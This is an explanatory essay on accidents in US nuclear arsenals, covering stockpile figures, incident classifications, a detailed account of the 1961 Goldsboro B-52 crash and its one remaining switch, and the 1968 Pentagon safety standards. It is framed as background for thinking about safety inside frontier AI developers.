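# Accidents in nuclear arsenals and what they suggest about safety inside frontier AI developers

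## Nuclear weapons, their few holders, and what counts as an accident

A nuclear weapon accident is an unplanned event involving a nuclear weapon, such as a crash, a fire, a loss or an unauthorized movement, whether or not anything explodes. The US government has acknowledged 32 serious accidents that happened between 1950 and 1980. Bombers crashed with bombs aboard, an air defense missile burned in its shelter, and crews dropped weapons into the sea that were never found. No accident anywhere is known to have set off a nuclear explosion.

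Reactors and the knowledge of how to run them have spread to many countries, but only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of organizations in each state look after those weapons.

### Who holds the weapons

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles, available to armed forces immediately or after some preparation. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

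| State | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

Russia and the United States own almost 86 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads stood on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total peaked during the Cold War at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists. The updated tally gives the same total of 12,187 for 2026, but the two counts are not independent because Kristensen and Korda work on both. Most of the nine governments publish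 almost nothing about their stockpiles, and Israel does not admit to having one.

A custodian is an organization that physically holds and handles a dangerous technology and is answerable for it. In the United States, the Department of Defense has custody of a nuclear weapon for most of its life. The National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency within the Department of Energy, designs and builds the weapon, transports it to and from the military, and eventually takes it apart. The US Air Force keeps custody of the 100 to 120 American bombs thought to be at bases in European NATO countries, so basing them abroad does not add custodians.

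The leaders of a few institutions held most of the responsibility for US nuclear weapons, but a very large workforce loaded, transported, guarded and repaired them. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), a critical commentary by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, cited an estimate that nearly 120,000 people had access to US nuclear weapons or weapons-grade material. The weapons were at hundreds of sites.

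### What is inside a weapon

The core, or pit, at the center of a nuclear weapon is made of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials are fissile, meaning their atoms can split in a chain reaction. Conventional high explosive surrounds the core. When the explosive goes off evenly on all sides, it squeezes the core until the chain reaction grows fast enough to cause a nuclear explosion. In a hydrogen bomb, this first nuclear explosion ignites a second, much larger stage.

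Compressing the core evenly is hard. In early bombs, 32 detonators had to fire in a precise pattern within less than a microsecond. A fire or a crash is more likely to set off the explosive at one spot, which pushes the core unevenly and should yield little or no nuclear energy. A central problem of weapon safety became how far designers could guarantee so low a yield.

The arming and fuzing chain controls the detonators. Arming removes the locks and supplies electrical power, while fuzing refers to the devices that determine when the weapon fires. In rough outline, a crew member on a US bomber of the late 1950s moved the arm/safe switch, which keeps the firing circuit from working until the crew deliberately arms the weapon. Dropping the bomb then pulled out safing pins and started a generator. Timers, pressure switches or a radar detected that the bomb had fallen far enough, and a firing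 unit stored up a charge and released it into the detonators. The journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote *Command and Control*, a history of American weapon accidents, told Drollette (2023) in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* that keeping stray electricity away from those detonators is "the bedrock of nuclear weapon safety".

The first generations of bombs had a cruder but better safeguard, which was that crews kept the fissile material in a separate capsule and inserted it only when they might need the bomb. Without the capsule, the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion. Sealed-pit weapons, introduced from the late 1950s on, lacked this protection because their cores were permanently built in.

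### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

For safety purposes, *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, defines a nuclear detonation as any instantaneous release of nuclear energy greater than that of four pounds of TNT, which is a very low threshold. According to Rowan's *A Perfect Record*, no warhead anywhere has detonated by accident in the 70 years since the nuclear age began.

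A bomb's conventional high explosive has gone off many times without causing a nuclear explosion. In March 1958 a B-47 bomber accidentally released a bomb over Mars Bluff, South Carolina. The explosion nearly destroyed a family's house, slightly injured six people and dug a crater 60 to 70 feet across. The nuclear capsule was not in the bomb or on the aircraft. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker above Palomares, Spain, and the high explosive in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground. These bombs had their cores inside, so the blasts scattered plutonium over the countryside, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Fire can also spread plutonium without a blast. In 1960 a burning missile in New Jersey contaminated the ground beneath it and a strip about 100 feet long where the firefighters' water drained away.

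Custody of a nuclear weapon can be lost without an explosion. In December 1965, an attack jet carrying a nuclear weapon rolled off the elevator of an American aircraft carrier in the Pacific and sank with its pilot. In 2007, an Air Force bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, and nobody guarded them for hours because nobody knew they were there. No one was harmed in the 2007 incident. But a custodian who doesn't know where a weapon is can't protect it from theft, fire or misuse, which is why this category belongs with the other two.

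### Always and never

American weapon engineers must ensure that a nuclear weapon will "always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President", in the Department of Defense's wording, and will never detonate in any other setting or for any other reason. The US term for the combination of safety, security and control that serves both requirements is "surety".

The two halves compete because the same hardware must both work reliably and fail safely. Each added lock is another part that may stick during an authorized launch, and each shortcut that saves time before a launch removes a barrier that might have stopped an accident. The separate capsule is the clearest example. It made an accidental nuclear explosion impossible, but someone had to install the capsule and close up the weapon before anyone could use it. The choice of explosive involves a similar tradeoff. Shock and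 heat hardly affect one type, but it is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind, and some weapons have no room for it.

Safety measures can also work against each other. In 1957 crews routinely removed a locking pin from the bomb release during takeoff and landing so that they could jettison the weapon if the aircraft got into trouble. That May, on the approach to Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, a bomb fell through the bomb bay doors as the crew removed the pin, and its high explosive detonated on the ground. After Mars Bluff the Air Force ordered crews to lock their bombs in. The Center for Defense Information pointed out that this made accidental drops less likely but increased the danger if an aircraft crashed with its bomb aboard.

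People inside the system openly acknowledged the trade-off between safety and readiness, at least in classified papers. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes a February 1959 study from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the engineering around the nuclear core. Its apparent drafter, a young physicist named Carl Carlson, concluded that with weapons at high readiness safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". That same month General Thomas Power, who commanded the US bomber force, wrote of finding "a point of balance" between safety and quick reaction. Power thought the chance of an accidental detonation was extremely remote and complained that some of the safety hardware got in the way of operations. Both men accepted the trade-off but disagreed about how much safety to give up, which no experiment could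 settle.

### Broken Arrows, Bent Spears and the list of 32

The US military sorts mishaps by code word. The terms come from a Defense Department directive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows*, and a set of Navy definitions from 1978 gives the ladder in full:

- Nucflash: an accidental or unauthorized event, involving a possible nuclear detonation, that could start a war.
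- Broken Arrow: an accident short of that, such as the explosion or burning of a weapon, radioactive contamination, a theft or loss, or a hazard to the public.
- Bent Spear: a significant incident that falls below the level of an accident. The 2007 flight to Louisiana was one.
- Dull Sword: any lesser incident.

Classification schemes differ on which incidents count as a Broken Arrow. The Navy's includes the theft of a weapon, while others give theft and loss a separate code word, Empty Quiver.

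The main public record is the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, which covers 1950 to 1980. An explosion at a Titan II missile silo in Arkansas in September 1980 prompted it, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2013). Government researchers spent that December and January reviewing the records of the armed services and the Department of Energy, applying then-current definitions to events up to thirty years old. The official tally was 17 in 1968, 27 in 1977 and later 32, according to *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014).

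The department left some events off its new list. In January 1966, a warhead separated from its missile aboard the frigate USS *Luce*, fell about eight feet and was dented. The department had included that event in its 1968 chronology but now downgraded it to a significant incident. It said the new list was complete to the best of its knowledge, but conceded that the services had followed different reporting rules in the early years. The Center for Defense Information called the summaries "incomplete, uneven, and vague".

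Schlosser complains that the list is both too long and too short. By his count, 16 of the 32 accidents could not have led to a nuclear detonation, often because the core was absent. One official entry describes an F-100 fighter at an unnamed Pacific base in January 1959, whose fuel tanks fell off and caught fire as the engine started. The plane had a weapon under its wing, but the capsule was not nearby. Schlosser describes a similar accident at Lakenheath, England, in January 1961, in which the flames engulfed a hydrogen bomb and firefighters put them out before the high explosive went off. The US and British governments denied the event, and it is not among the 32. The list also omits four failed Thor missile launches at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, which Maggelet and Oskins include, although the department told the press about at least two of them at the time.

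Schlosser obtained a much longer list that had been kept secret, a 225-page Defense Department document that records about 1,000 accidents and incidents from July 1957 to March 1967. Many were trivial and some were grave. When he showed it to Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, two leading safety engineers at Sandia during the Cold War, neither had seen it before. Carlson's study had recommended in 1959 that the military report every accident and incident to the agency that built the weapons. Whatever reporting followed, this record evidently did not reach two of the people best placed to use it.

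The number of American accidents is 32 or about a thousand, depending on what counts as an accident, and neither figure measures how often a weapon came close to a nuclear explosion.

### A record that is mostly American

The United States normally would neither confirm nor deny the presence of its nuclear weapons anywhere, and for diplomatic reasons the 1981 list omits the location of every overseas accident except Palomares and Thule, Greenland. But journalists and archivists can file legal requests for old US documents and sometimes get them. The public has far less information about the other eight nuclear states. The Soviet Union also had accidents, as the Nuclear Museum's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016) notes, but outsiders cannot say how many. Schlosser infers from the high Soviet rate of industrial accidents that there must have been several, which is a reasonable guess.

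The long American list of accidents is therefore not evidence that Americans were the most careless custodians, or that states with no listed accidents were safe. American patterns also may not hold elsewhere, because other states expose their weapons to different hazards. Pakistan is thought to store all its warheads separately from its missiles, and India nearly all of them, and stored warheads are not at risk of falling from a bomber. We can be more confident that there has been no accidental nuclear detonation than in any count of lesser accidents, since a large nuclear explosion would be very hard to hide.

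The public record of accidents is unlikely to improve soon, because governments that withhold the number of their warheads are unlikely to volunteer information about accidents with them. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal. The last treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on deployed strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

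Most of the incidents in the American documents are near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The physicist Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described one to Schlosser. At a NATO base in 1960, he watched handlers unload an atomic bomb from an aircraft by pulling out its arming wires, which started the arming sequence. Schlosser told Drollette that such episodes were rarely written down. Whether they are recorded depends largely on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats hazards, warnings and bad news. A crew that sees nothing wrong with pulling the wires will probably not report it, so an organization with poor habits may have fewer recorded incidents than one with good habits. Even a well-documented near miss is ambiguous, because either safeguards or luck may have prevented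 the harm, and scholars of accidents have argued over which since the 1980s.

What happens when a few organizations manage a catastrophic risk and also keep the records of their own mistakes? Are frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, similar enough to those organizations to learn from them?

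## 1958 to 1961: armed bombers in the air and the Goldsboro crash

In the late 1950s the United States stopped using separate nuclear capsules, its simplest protection against an accidental nuclear explosion, and bombers began to fly over American towns with complete hydrogen bombs aboard. On 24 January 1961, one of these bombers broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and both of its bombs fell out. The fall set off nearly all of one bomb's firing sequence, and a single switch stopped the sequence from finishing.

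### What officials believed in 1958

Department of Defense officials later explained that a bomb without its capsule held only natural uranium, so there would be no contamination even if its high explosive went off in an accident. Once sealed-pit weapons replaced these bombs, safety depended on keeping the detonators from firing.

The Mark 39, the hydrogen bomb in the Goldsboro crash, changed from a removable core to a sealed one. Crews of the original version inserted the core in flight with a special mechanism. The designers removed that mechanism from the next version, which made the bomb lighter and let it run on smaller batteries. These sealed-pit Mark 39s began entering the stockpile in March 1957, according to *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*. To make up for losing the safeguard of a separate core, the designers added pins to hold the bomb's arming rods,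 which took considerable force to pull, and a switch to isolate the firing circuit if a fire set off the batteries.

If Soviet missiles or bombers struck without warning, American bombers on the ground might never take off. A 1958 paper of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, stated that part of Strategic Air Command, the US bomber force, had to stay on "continual alert status fully armed". That requirement led to airborne alert, the practice of keeping bombers with nuclear weapons in the air at all times, which lasted until 1968. It began on a small scale in September 1958, when one bomb wing launched a B-52 every six hours.

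Early in 1958 President Eisenhower and General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke optimistically about weapon safety to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, without knowing that sealed-pit weapons were on the way. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, pointed this out. He warned that if the high explosive went off in a crash, plutonium would spread beyond the area of the blast and people might have to leave their homes. The Joint Chiefs answered that a weapon needed four separate control mechanisms to detonate, which made an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor". On 29 August an officer briefing Eisenhower on the new weapons called an inadvertent nuclear detonation extremely remote and said the probability "approaches zero", according to the text published by the National Security Archive.

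The briefing officer's assurance depended on the weapon having "proper safety controls", and there was very little experience to show whether it did. Ten weeks later, on 4 November 1958, a B-47 carrying a sealed-pit Mark 39 caught fire on take-off from Dyess Air Force Base in Texas and crashed. The bomb's high explosive detonated and left a crater 35 feet across. There was no nuclear yield, as the briefing had promised, but Strauss had also been right, because the blast scattered enriched uranium, which this bomb had in its core instead of plutonium.

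### Carlson's survey and Power's letter

In a survey from February 1959, Carl Carlson called safety a matter of playing percentages. He put the risk that a weapon would go off spontaneously, leaving out human error, at one in a hundred million. He worried mostly about things that estimate didn't cover. The arsenal was growing, the sealed-pit weapon was a "new species", and people might do things the circuit designers hadn't allowed for. Carlson considered the possibility that an overzealous officer would set off a weapon without orders, and he wanted bombs that would resist sabotage and "impulsive or psychotic actions". He favored a "wooden" bomb, sealed and tamper-proof, which would leave people little to do around its critical parts.

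He also thought officials might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a nuclear war. Even if they did not, public anger might force the military to cut back its readiness, which Carlson thought would also be a disaster. William Stevens, the Sandia safety engineer, later called the survey the Atomic Energy Commission's "first manifesto" on nuclear safety, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

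The T-249, a device that Carlson singled out, comes up again at Goldsboro. It was a control box, fitted in nearly all US nuclear bombers, that a crew member used to arm the bombs. Safety experts thought it was "too easy to arm a bomb". The Air Force planned to keep the box locked, and others proposed a separate "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm. The eventual remedy was the T-380 readiness switch, mounted apart from the T-249 so that a second crew member had to agree.

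General Power wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that same month that he trusted the cockpit controls and the rule that two people had to act together. But he proposed getting rid of the lanyards, cords that ran from the crew compartment to the safing pins in the bombs and let the crew pull the pins before an attack. He thought another arrangement would suit operations better. He did not object that an accident might pull the pins, which is what happened two years later.

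### The crash

On 15 January 1961 Strategic Air Command doubled its airborne alert flights to 12 a day. Nine days later, around half past midnight, a B-52G from Seymour Johnson Air Force Base crashed on farmland about 12 miles north of Goldsboro.

The most direct account is by Bickelman (1961), in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*. H. D. Bickelman was Sandia's representative in a group of specialists who flew in from New Mexico on the day of the crash. The bomber was refueling over the Atlantic when the tanker crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing, and the tanker pulled away. The base told the bomber's commander, Major Walter Tulloch, to stay over the ocean and burn off fuel, but the leak became a major rupture and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. Tulloch still had control, and the base told him to land.

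Before landing a damaged aircraft, pilots would rehearse the landing at about 10,000 feet to check they could still control it. Tulloch was doing this when he lost control completely. The aircraft had apparently lost all or part of a wing. He ordered the crew to bail out, and five of the eight survived. One of them, Lieutenant Adam Mattocks, had no ejection seat and climbed out through the top hatch. The survivors said both bombs were still aboard when they left, with every switch set to safe.

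The B-52 then broke up at around 9,000 feet and scattered wreckage along a mile and a half of its flight path. The G model carried fuel inside the structure of its wings, which were under about 60 per cent more stress in flight than earlier wings. The Air Force began strengthening the G model's wings in 1964.

The flight operated under rules that both the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission had approved. Crews had to seal the bomb racks in the locked position, seal the T-249 and the T-380 at safe, and leave the safing pins in the bombs. There is no sign that this crew broke these rules.

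### How the bomb was meant to fire

In an attack, the Mark 39 Mod 2 would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. The crew pulls the safing pins with the lanyards, which frees the arming rods.
2. The pilot turns the readiness switch. The navigator can now use the T-249 to send a 28-volt signal down a wire to the arm/safe switch inside the bomb, which turns from safe to arm.
3. The crew drops the bomb. As it leaves the aircraft, the arming rods pull out and trigger a small generator. Its pulse of current starts a low-voltage battery and a timer, and the parachute opens.
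4. When the bomb has fallen far enough, a pressure switch closes. Current flows through the arm/safe switch and closes another switch, which connects the firing unit to a high-voltage battery.
5. After 42 seconds the timer starts the high-voltage battery, which charges the firing unit.
6. The bomb hits the ground. Crystals in its nose are crushed, and the firing unit discharges into the detonators.

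People had to carry out the first two steps and decide to release the bomb. The rest of the sequence ran automatically in response to signs that the bomb was falling, on the assumption that someone had dropped it.

### What happened inside the two bombs

The investigators numbered the bombs, and the state of the parts they recovered shows how far each had got.

| Part | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
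| Arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Generator and low-voltage battery | Worked | Worked |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran its full 42 seconds | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
| Pressure switch | All contacts closed | Two contacts closed |
| Arm/safe switch | Safe | Indicator at "arm", contacts never closed |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| High-voltage safing switch | Safe | Destroyed on impact |
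| Firing unit | Not charged | Not charged |
| Nose crystals | Crushed | Crushed |

Weapon 1 hung in the rear bomb bay and left the aircraft at about 9,000 feet. Bickelman noticed that the holes for its safing pins were undamaged, so the pins must have come out lengthwise, much as they would have if a crew member had pulled the lanyard. The twisting of the aircraft had pulled them out. The bomb then slid off its rack in a way that drew out the arming rods, and from that point its mechanism operated as it would have in an attack. The generator worked, the parachute opened, the timer ran down, and the high-voltage battery came up to power. The bomb landed upright with its nose about 18 inches into the soil and its parachute in the trees. The impact crushed the crystals in the nose, which produced the signal to fire.

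The arm/safe switch was still at safe, so no current had passed through it. As a result, the high-voltage safing switch had not closed and the firing unit held no charge for the signal to release. Bickelman concluded that the arm/safe switch, "the primary safing device", had prevented full operation.

Weapon 2 stayed with the wreckage longer. It fell from the front bay with its rack still attached and came free of the rack at perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 feet, which Bickelman estimated from how long the timer had run. Searchers found the rack almost intact, with its own safing pins in place and a large piece of the aircraft still fixed to one side. The lock had held, but the structure it was attached to had broken off the aircraft.

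The arming rods pulled out of this bomb as well, but its parachute failed to open, for reasons the investigators could not explain. It hit the ground at full speed before the timer could start the high-voltage battery. The impact left a crater five feet deep and nine feet wide. The high explosive had not detonated, though the people who first saw the crater assumed it had. Crews dug through the mud and found the explosive crumbled in the bomb's first stage, about 20 feet down. They never found the second stage, which contained enriched uranium. The government bought an easement that forbids digging deeper than five feet at the spot.

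Jack ReVelle, one of the bomb disposal officers, remembered his sergeant telling him that Weapon 2's arm/safe switch was "on arm" when the recovery team dug it out. Representatives of the Atomic Energy Commission wondered why the bomb had been a dud. Two Sandia engineers, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, explained why in their analysis of February 1961. The impact had turned the indicator drum to "arm", but it had also torn the moving parts of the switch away from the contacts, so the circuit never closed. By the time the drum turned, the bomb was already in the ground with no high-voltage power.

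Weapon 1 was the near miss, although the switch on Weapon 2 showed "arm". Weapon 2 could not have produced a nuclear explosion even with a working switch in that position. The National Security Archive mistook Weapon 2 for the more dangerous bomb when it published the analysis in 2014, and corrected the error within days, after hearing from Eric Schlosser.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Before take-off, Weapon 1 had a locked rack, pinned rods and an arm/safe switch. The break-up defeated the rack and the pins within the same few seconds, so multiplying the three safeguards' failure probabilities as if they were independent would have underestimated the risk of all three failing.

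### Which switch, how large a bomb, and was the core inside?

The MC-772 switch inside Weapon 1 prevented a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro. Accounts of the crash confuse it with the T-249, the control box in the navigator's compartment. The National Security Archive's postings of 2014 and 2022 both credit the T-249, but it was no longer connected to either bomb when they hit the ground. Fire had badly damaged the navigator's compartment, and the few recovered pieces of the T-249 units did not show how they had been set. Bickelman could only infer from the state of the bombs that the cockpit controls had been at safe.

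The distinction matters in judging how close the accident came to a nuclear detonation. The MC-772 was meant to turn only when the T-249, the cockpit control, sent it a 28-volt signal over a wire. If that wire could pick up 28 volts from another source, the bomb could arm even with the T-249 sealed at safe.

Popular accounts often exaggerate the size of the bombs, which were Mark 39s with a yield of about 3.8 megatons each. Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* described them as 24-megaton weapons, a figure that goes back to a 1962 popular book by the physicist Ralph Lapp. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) was more accurate, putting the yield at 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

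In *The final switch*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) used a computer model to estimate the effects of a detonation at Goldsboro. Because the bomb was built to explode on the ground, it would have produced a great deal of fallout, with hazardous levels over tens of thousands of square miles and fatal levels over nearly a thousand.

The Goldsboro bombs were complete, although some people remember them as having had no nuclear core. Hansen reproduced an account that described them as "without nuclear capsule" but explained that they were most likely sealed-pit weapons, to which the phrase does not apply. Wellerstein suspects that people are thinking of a bomb that a crew jettisoned off Georgia in 1958.

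### Was it really one switch?

For years the public had little reason to think a bomb had nearly detonated. Newspapers reported the crash the next day and said the bombs were unarmed. Bickelman praised the Air Force for how it handled the press and noted that the local papers lost interest after the second day.

Some people inside the government disagreed. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, described two crashes, in North Carolina and Texas, to a meeting of defense and State Department officials. According to the meeting notes, he said a nuclear explosion had been averted by "literally the failure of two wires to cross". He had a reason to stress the danger, because he was arguing against letting commanders use nuclear weapons without the President's order, but his remark about the wires was a fair summary of the engineering problem.

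Parker Jones, who supervised the nuclear weapon safety department at Sandia, made the fullest case in a 1969 memo titled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". He was checking Lapp's account for errors, and he corrected the inflated yield and some other mistakes but agreed with the main point. KVPR's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* quotes him as writing that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had kept the country from a major catastrophe. Schlosser obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act, and the *Guardian* published it in September 2013.

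Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the Mark 39 Mod 2. Two were "not effective in the air", as Bateman quoted him, and a third failed during the fall, which left only the arm/safe switch. Michael Krepon's *Ghosts in the Machine* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) said that three of the four failed. Jones's wording is a harsher criticism of the design, because it means two of the four could not have protected a bomb falling from an aircraft even if they had worked perfectly, and this bomb was regularly carried on aircraft. The Joint Chiefs had also counted four mechanisms when they called the risk negligible in 1958. Their list may have differed from Jones's, but the number of safeguards was clearly a poor measure of safety.

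Jones then considered the remaining switch. A B-52 that breaks up in the air is likely to release its bombs, and Weapon 1's release had closely resembled a deliberate one. Jones thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have put voltage on the "arm" line, in which case the bomb could have exploded with a nuclear yield. He concluded that the Mark 39 Mod 2 "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert (also quoted in Lincoln Daily News, 2013).

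At Goldsboro the danger was that the bomb's own firing unit would send current to all the detonators at once, as in an attack. The usual reassurance, that a fire or a crash sets off the high explosive unevenly, does not address that danger. Wellerstein made this point in response to readers who thought the danger was exaggerated.

Other engineers and writers have answered that the switch worked as intended. Bickelman had written in 1961 that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner". A blog quoted in the discussion thread *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961* called the alarm "unfounded hysteria". The blogger argued that the switch could turn to "arm" only after two crew members applied power from the aircraft at a specific voltage for a specific time. Nobody did so, and on this view the bomb was never close to exploding, because an accident could not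 complete the one remaining step.

This is the best argument on the sceptical side, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the switch had sometimes moved without a command from the crew. In a film that Sandia made for its own staff, which Wellerstein transcribed, an engineer mentions "some 30-some incidents" in which the ready-safe switch, another name for the arm/safe switch, operated inadvertently. R. N. Brodie, who reviewed the history of weapon safety for Sandia in 1987, explained that any source of 28 volts could drive the switch's motor, and that the wire leading to it might be tens of feet long. He asked how anyone could argue that 28 volts would never reach that wire in a severe accident. Brodie concluded that if Weapon 1's switch had operated by mistake before the aircraft broke up, there would have been a nuclear detonation.

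Brodie wrote in his review that the high explosive in the other bomb had detonated on impact, and Wellerstein repeated this, but Bickelman had seen the parts and ruled it out. The error does not affect Brodie's account of the switch, which agrees with the film and with Jones.

The thirty-odd incidents are also hard to turn into a probability. They involved similar switches over many years, and nobody has published how many switches were in service, for how long, or how many incidents came from crew mistakes rather than stray current. The incidents show that the switch could operate when no one intended it, but not whether the chance of that during the few violent seconds over Goldsboro was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

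Other popular versions of the claim state how many steps toward detonation the bomb completed. In 1983 McNamara said six of seven, according to KVPR, while This Day in Aviation's *24 January 1961* gives five of six or six of seven. These fractions depend on how one divides the sequence. Once Weapon 1's pins and rods were out, most of the steps followed from the fall, so the fractions are misleading if read as the share of independent barriers that failed. The high-voltage safing switch and the firing unit did not operate because they needed the arm/safe switch to operate first.

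So Jones's sentence is accurate for Weapon 1 and wrong for Weapon 2, which also lacked the time it needed. In the Sandia film, one engineer said that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", and others could say that every switch operated but one. Both descriptions are true, and the disagreement is about whether a design that leaves one switch to prevent a detonation is good enough. Jones thought it was not, and the record of that type of switch supports him. Scott Sagan and other scholars later studied the broader question of how far extra safeguards can be trusted.

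### What changed at once

In January 1960, a year before the crash, officials had approved ALT 197, a modification that replaced the MC-772 with a new arm/safe switch. With the old switch at safe, a falling bomb could still start its low-voltage battery and go through most of its sequence. The new switch was meant to keep that battery from starting, so that a bomb at safe would have no electrical power. Technicians had made several other modifications to the two Goldsboro bombs but not this one.

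De Montmollin and Hoagland concluded that the lanyard-controlled pins "cannot be relied upon" to keep the firing sequence from starting in this sort of accident. They recommended making the change as rapidly as possible on all bombs in the Mark 39 family used on airborne alert. ALT 197 also removed the need for the pins and lanyards, as General Power had wanted. The military withdrew every unmodified Mark 39 Mod 2 from deployment until technicians had fitted the new switch.

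Strategic Air Command continued the flights, reorganizing its routes several times during 1961, and was still launching 12 armed bombers a day in late 1962. In October 1961 Sandia Corporation produced a second safety survey, *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, whose stated goal was still a "satisfactory balance" between peacetime safety and the needs of operations. Sandia's engineers had become more careful about the word "negligible", which the Joint Chiefs had used in 1958. They wrote that the risk of equipment malfunction was "never assumed to be negligible".

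On 14 March 1961, seven weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, carrying two Mark 39s fitted with the new switch under the ALT 197 modification. Neither exploded, but the low-voltage battery in one had started, even though the switch was set to safe and should have made that impossible. Investigators thought the impact had probably shorted a cable, letting current bypass the switch.

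## 1961 to 1979: new safety standards and the weapons that did not meet them

Strategic Air Command kept armed bombers in the air after the Yuba City crash. Those flights ended in 1968, after two more crashes had spread plutonium in Spain and Greenland. That year the Pentagon set numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, and Sandia began designing weapons that could meet them. But the limits applied to future weapons, and thousands of older ones stayed in service. In 1974 Sandia's engineers asked to rebuild or retire the worst of these. The Pentagon took more than four years to agree, and it agreed only in principle.

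### Palomares, Thule and the end of airborne alert

The collision above Palomares in January 1966 killed seven of the eleven men aboard the two aircraft. One of the four bombs sank in the Mediterranean, and searchers did not recover it until 7 April. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, calls it the first accident to cause widespread contamination. The American and Spanish governments had to negotiate how much contamination could remain after the cleanup. Stevens's history is a participant's account, since he managed Sandia's nuclear safety department from 1968 and is candid about whose side he was on. Schlosser nevertheless considers it the best history of the subject, according to the National Security Archive.

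Strategic Air Command cut back its airborne alert flights after Palomares. Stevens understood the official reason to be cost. Missiles on land and in submarines had been assigned the most urgent targets, and keeping bombers in the air was an expensive way to cover the rest.

On 21 January 1968 a B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The command kept a bomber over the base's missile warning station so that, if the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether it had been attacked. One crew member died. The crash and fire destroyed all four bombs, and their high explosive went off, scattering plutonium over the ice. The cleanup took four months. According to a Danish study that the National Security Archive finds convincing, searchers never found a uranium part from the second stage of one bomb. The United States then ended airborne alert altogether.

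The United States ended its airborne alert flights in 1968, seven years after the Goldsboro crash, in which a bomb came much closer to a nuclear explosion than the public knew. The two later crashes, near Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, left contamination in other countries and were widely reported, and by then missiles had made the flights easier to give up. It's hard to say how much the decision came from learning that the flights were unsafe.

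### One in a million of what?

Before 1968, the requirements for a new warhead typically limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation from random component failure to one in a million, without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Pentagon's link with the Atomic Energy Commission. He saw that if the limit applied to each weapon, it allowed a risk of one in a hundred across an arsenal of 10,000 weapons, which no official could defend in public. Sandia's engineers told him they had meant one in a million for each weapon in each accident.

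Walske issued new standards on 14 March 1968 that separated everyday conditions from accidents. Stevens reproduces the letter, so the exact terms are available:

| Conditions | Highest permitted probability of a premature nuclear detonation | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environments: expected storage, handling and operations | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Weapon, over its lifetime |
| Abnormal environments: conditions in which the weapon need not stay fully reliable, such as a fire or crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | Weapon, each time an accident exposes it |

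These limits applied to missile warheads until launch, and to bombs until the crew sent the signal that begins arming. A looser limit of one in 10,000 applied to a warhead between launch and its final arming signal.

The National Security Archive, summarizing R. N. Brodie's 1987 history for Sandia, describes the standard differently, as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. Walske's letter contains no such limit, but the figure may come from the letter's limit for normal conditions, which is one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime. At that limit, ten thousand weapons carry a combined lifetime risk of one in 100,000, or one in a million a year if they serve for ten years. The limit for accidents applies separately to each weapon in each accident.

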